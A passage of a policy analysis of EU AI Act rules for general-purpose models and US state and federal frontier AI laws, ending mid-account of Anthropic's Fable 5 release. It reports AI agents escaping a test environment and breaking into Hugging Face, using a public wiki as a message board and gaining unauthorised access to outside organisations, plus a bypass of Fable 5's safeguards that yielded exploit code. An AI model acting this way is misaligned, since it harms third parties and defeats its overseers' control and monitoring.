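The first two duties do not apply if the start-up releases the model under a free and open-source licence, makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, and does not charge for it. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines adds that the duty to appoint a representative also does not apply. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. This makes sense because anyone can inspect an open model's weights but can learn little from them about whose work the developer trained on.

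### Notification and rebuttal above 10^25

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider knows that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the start-up settles its plan for the large model on 1 March and intends to begin training in May, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. In the notice, the start-up must give its estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it calculated the estimate.

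A provider that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep counting the compute it uses. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main run as work on the same model. A round of reinforcement learning a year after release could therefore take the total over the threshold.

The start-up can argue in its notice that the large model should not count as posing systemic risk. The act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The start-up can submit benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model will fall short of that level, along with details such as the model's architecture and data. The burden of proof is on the start-up. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with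 good safeguards still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to manage.

Submitting these arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission is inclined to reject them, it must send the start-up a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the start-up. The start-up must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

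Article 52 allows such rebuttals only "exceptionally", so the legislators seem to have expected few to succeed. But the level of ability that the Commission counts as most advanced can change. As leading models improve and the 10^25 figure stays the same, developers will have a good argument for more of the models above it. The start-up would probably have one in December 2026 for its large model, trained with about 40% of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024.

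### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also impose the systemic-risk duties on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

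The Commission's power to designate individual models is the act's main way to cover distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one whose training compute doesn't count toward the small model's total. Designation is slower than the compute threshold because the Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence and make a decision, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

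If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The duties then apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, and the provider also risks a fine.

### What Article 55 adds

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four further duties.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Possible example for the large model |
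|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results | Have biologists try to get usable instructions for making a pathogen |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | Add filters, limit access or postpone release |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay | Report that an agent running on the model broke into another company's servers |
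| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Restrict which employees can copy the weights |

The duties are continuous and also apply to open-source models. A provider that publishes its weights cannot later withdraw the copies or watch how people use them, so it has to do most of its assessment before release.

The article does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which tests a provider must run. Like the essential requirements for high-risk systems, it is too general to follow without another document.

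### Modifying another developer's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. To exceed that, a company would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion further tokens, which would cost around $9 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. A more typical fine-tuning run, using 1% of the original compute, takes 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP and creates no provider duties, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the 10^23 criterion.

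During the consultation, the threshold for modifying systemic-risk models was a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. A modification of Llama 3 using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have exceeded that threshold, although it is well below a third of the compute used to train the model. The final guidelines keep the fixed figure as a fallback for companies that cannot find or estimate the original model's compute, as will often happen with closed models.

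A company that exceeds the one-third threshold must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

The rule exempts almost every business that adapts a model from a provider's obligations, but compute is a poor measure of how a modification changes a model's behavior. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A company that did this would not become a provider, so the act mostly relies on the original provider to anticipate such modifications.

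### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter, the longest, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

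Under the safety chapter, the start-up would first write a framework explaining how it assesses and manages systemic risk. It would then have to examine at least four risks for the large model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It would define levels of risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and decide in advance which levels it would accept. It would then test the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and could release it only if the risk was at a level it had accepted. It would also have to send the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

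The act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets specific deadlines. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to submit an initial report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health or fundamental rights.

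The chapter also covers how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Commitment 8 makes it harder to leave conflicts of interest unaddressed, such as when the founder of a small start-up wants to launch a model and also judges its safety.

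The code still leaves the most important judgement to the company, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge criteria that look too lax, but it has no official figure to compare them with.

The Commission's list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The list contained no major Chinese developer.

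Meta's objection has some merit where the code turns a general duty into a detailed procedure. But even though Meta refused to sign the code, it must still satisfy Article 55 and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Signing the code has practical benefits. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the code, so the company doesn't have to justify its methods separately. The Commission may also consider the company's commitments when it sets a fine, and it has warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, but that promise covered only the year to August 2026 and has expired.

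### Why a code and not a harmonised standard?

The EU relied on a code rather than a harmonised standard mainly because of timing. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025, a year after the act entered into force, while a harmonised standard usually takes about three years. Drafting began in autumn 2024 and took about ten months. The code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 but, unlike the high-risk standards, was ready before the duties were due to start.

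A code also suited the subject better than a standard. Standards bodies usually write down methods that an industry already uses, and in 2024 only a handful of companies had tried to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge or loss of control. A code is easier to revise as those methods change. It suits supervision by a single authority, since the AI Office can discuss compliance directly with a few dozen providers. High-risk systems come from thousands of companies, supervised by authorities in 27 countries, so those companies have a greater need for a technical standard that every authority will accept.

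The code gives providers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would. They can follow it to demonstrate compliance, but they gain no presumption of conformity. The act lets them rely on a code until a harmonised standard is published, and following that standard would then give them the presumption. No such standard exists yet for systemic-risk models.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

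The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and exercises them through the AI Office. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
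| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the Lisbon start-up had a turnover of €40 million, 3% would be €1.2 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply, more than a third of a year's revenue. The Commission can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before issuing an order under Article 93, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

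The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, targeting those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a further request backed by the threat of a fine.

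The requests followed a series of incidents with AI agents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The timing matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Asked about the incidents, the spokesman pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

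In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, the AI Office had sent both companies information requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

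Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they escaped. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope. The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when it is essential to a service the company sells.

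The Commission's case looks strongest when the escaped model is a further development of one already on sale, since the Commission treats the two as the same model. It looks much weaker for an entirely new model that no customer has used. If the EU's Court of Justice took the narrow view, a developer would have no duty under Article 55 when it knows least about what its model can do. Legislators would probably have to close this serious gap.

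The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined a model provider, ordered one to restrict a model, or designated a model below 10^25. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of action is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

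### The dispute over the 10^25 figure

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission would make these changes through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

Pressure to use this power began before the duties applied. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped chair the drafting of the code, also supported revising the threshold. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, proposed a threshold of 10^26, on the grounds that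 10^25 covers less capable models than the legislators intended.

The case for raising the figure is that legislators chose it in 2023 to pick out the most advanced models, and by 2026 it also covers models that are plainly not among them. The Lisbon start-up would have to notify, prepare a rebuttal and comply with Article 55 in the meantime, even though its model probably adds little to the risks other models already pose. The AI Office would have to spend some of its limited staff time on the file. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare both of them this work and match the usual American threshold.

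The argument against raising the threshold to 10^26 is that developers can now get more ability from the same compute, so some models between 10^25 and 10^26 may be more dangerous than the models the legislators had in mind. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that many models were probably passing the current threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He concluded that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with measures of capability.

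That combination seems better than changing the threshold alone. If the Commission only raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to find and designate each dangerous model below it. Yet an internal note from early 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission could therefore change the threshold, which is the easier task, before it works on the criteria.

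So far it has done neither. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. By April 2026 it had still not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to act and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July 2026 amendment to the act did not change the figure, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December 2026.

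Delay's one advantage for developers is that they can plan a long training run around a stable threshold. But Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to change the threshold so that it can keep up with the technology without a new law. The Commission has not used this power, despite almost three years of rapid progress since legislators settled on the figure. Meanwhile, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold but is well behind the leading models has to rely on the rebuttal procedure for each such model.

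## What do US state laws require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These laws mainly require the largest of these companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents. As of December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

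### SB 1047 and the veto

California first tried a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also covers models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

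Heim and Koessler (2024) put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. At that price, a training run would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to pass the bill's $100 million cost test as well. That figure would have risen as computation became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold, so the bill would never have covered a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

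The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and required annual outside audits of compliance from 2026. If a model caused harm, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

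Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

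Newsom is right about small models, but that is a reason to cover them as well as the large ones. His point about settings applies well to hiring software but less well to biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so through an ordinary chatbot.

### How the expert report shaped SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state would make developers disclose more, because they know the most about their models' risks, and would give outsiders ways to check what they disclose. The report recommended public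 information about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, evaluations by third parties, and a system for reporting incidents. It also recommended that lawmakers be able to update any threshold or replace the metric.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on these recommendations. For example, it requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them voluntarily, as the report had suggested. Late amendments weakened the bill, as the Assembly committee's analysis shows.

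| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to which developers are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
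| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

SB 53 left out the audits, so it kept much of the transparency the report recommended but little of the verification. The California Legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had questioned whether the cost and amount of computation should decide which models to regulate, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. Its duties are much lighter, though, so a poorly chosen threshold does less damage.

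### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the act does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data.

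A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. This definition seems to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted the law to also state explicitly that the original developer is not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.

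A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The business groups objected to this test too, and the expert report had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because they could miss small companies with risky models and catch big companies in other industries that were only exploring AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem because a company that has never trained a frontier model has no duties, whatever its revenue. The first problem remains, since a start-up with $2 billion from investors and little revenue could train a model as capable as any on the market and have far fewer duties than its established rivals.

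| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it, review it yearly, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report for a new or substantially modified model | Give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | Summarise the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
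| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
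| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Civil penalties | None under the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

### A company's own framework becomes binding

The core of SB 53 is the frontier AI framework, which must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects unreleased model weights, and uses outside assessors. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying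 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 lets a company choose the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, but legally requires the company to follow them. Several leading developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily before the act made them binding. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, such as those from NIST and ISO, but the act does not require compliance with those standards.

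A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so the act gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove specific promises. The duty to publish and justify changes discourages this, because journalists and competitors can compare the old and new versions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's argument that, without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon such a programme quietly, but the company can still weaken it openly.

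### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

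The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale described above. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

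A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore not have to tell California if nobody was hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU's code of practice would have to report the theft within five days. The definition would also be hard to apply to an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. If nobody was injured, the duty to report would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and what the test was designed to elicit. The act's omission of many dangerous events is a more serious problem than its 15-day deadline. The business groups complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, but the act lets a developer file an amended report later.

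Whistleblowers can partly fill this gap. SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

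California's whistleblower protections for safety staff at frontier developers do not cover contractors who test models, although these contractors may see the same problems. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. A product engineer who reported a legal but dangerous practice would therefore have weaker protection than a colleague on the safety team.

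### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. A small frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a civil penalty under the act, though an employee it punished for speaking up could still sue. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act. The business groups called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The act addresses much of this objection by requiring the amount to depend on the severity of the violation.

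In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. SB 53 addresses only part of such a complaint. It bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not generally require adequate safeguards.

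### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with SB 53's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise adopted much of SB 53's text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

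Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which had passed both chambers almost unanimously. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws use the 10^26 threshold and distinguish large frontier developers from other frontier developers.

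| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
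| Extra duties for large developers | None | File ownership and business information | File similar information, pay fees and have an annual audit |

Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer has until noon on Thursday to report the incident in New York and Illinois, and until 16 March in California. It would probably write one report for the earliest deadline and send it to all three states.

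New York's law also gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore add detail without a new statute, whereas California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on definitions.

The Illinois audit restores part of what California removed from SB 53. Unlike outsiders, an auditor can compare a company's published framework with what its staff do. But *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that Illinois has no system for licensing and supervising the auditors. The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Late amendments clarified who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit must include,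 according to the Daily Herald, but they can't remove that incentive.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to a new Justice Department task force, which could then sue. The order also provides for conditions on federal funding.

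Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) stresses that the order does not cancel any state law. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president cannot create such a conflict just by announcing a policy. The task force, which the Attorney General set up on 9 January, has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The order evidently did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which passed SB 315 the following spring.

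The first lawsuit challenged a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and permitting discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The state and its opponents jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that a magistrate judge then shielded alleged violations from penalties until two weeks after a decision on an injunction. The legislature replaced the act before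 it took effect.

The administration can call the pause a success, but it was not a ruling on the federal argument. That argument would be little use against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. By early December 2026, the Justice Department did not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

A suit against these state laws would more likely rely on the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting state laws that discriminate against or excessively burden trade between states. SB 53 applies equally to developers from every state, which makes a challenge difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to California's rules on pork, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A free speech claim might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social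 media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other contested content. California could answer that SB 53 mostly requires facts about a company's safety practices, not its opinions on political controversies.

### One national rule or several state laws?

The Attorney General's memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), quotes Trump's warning that 50 different regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is a good argument against 50 different laws on hiring software, which many small companies sell, but a much weaker one against the frontier laws. Few start-ups can afford 10^26 operations, and those that can are exempt from most of the duties until their revenue passes $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as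 substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

Other arguments for a federal rule are stronger. Biological weapons and cyberattacks threaten the whole country, and federal agencies have classified intelligence and experienced model testers that a state emergency office lacks. A de facto national standard also lets legislators in three states make decisions for people in the other 47, who cannot vote them out. The state laws could also diverge as New York's regulator writes rules and California revisits its definitions. Even Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but added that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

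The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a frontier law. States can also test ideas before the whole country adopts them. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that states would pioneer new policies while working towards harmonisation. This is roughly what happened when New York adopted much of California's text and Illinois added audits.

Such experiments have limited value, however, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws. If audits make a developer more careful, its models will be safer in California as well as Illinois, so researchers cannot use California as a comparison group. They can still compare the developers' conduct before and after 2028.

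A national rule written by Congress could solve the problems of duplication and expertise, provided it was at least as demanding as the laws it replaced. The executive order cannot, because even if the task force won every case, developers would have fewer state duties and no new federal ones. SB 53 already offers a way to reduce duplication without displacing state law. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting rules by following it. If the developer fails to follow it, it violates California law, even if the document is voluntary federal guidance.

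## What can US agencies require of developers under existing law?

No federal statute gives an agency a general power to demand an AI model for testing or to decide whether a developer may release it. Agencies do have narrower powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act survey power used for the 2023 reporting duty. In June 2026 the Trump administration announced a voluntary scheme for testing top models before release. Ten days later it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market, which gave the leading developers good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

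### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
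- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to help secure critical infrastructure

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Summaries such as King & Spalding's describe the 30 days as coming before public release. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

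The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the work. They must consult several others, including the White House's National Cyber Director and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, NIST's model-testing unit, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers. Any role CAISI plays therefore depends on what other officials ask of it.

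Section 3 also says that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using its export powers.

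### A threshold based on hacking ability

The order covers models based on their ability in cyber operations, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring that ability and set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model has reached that level. The order could therefore exclude a model trained with 10^27 operations that is poor at finding software flaws, and cover a better one trained with far less compute.

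The order's test measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it covers only hacking. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

Developers also cannot apply this test by themselves. A company can estimate its training compute before training starts, but it can't run a classified benchmark it has never seen. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company that wants to be sure whether its model meets the test has to ask the government, which already means taking part in the scheme.

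### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

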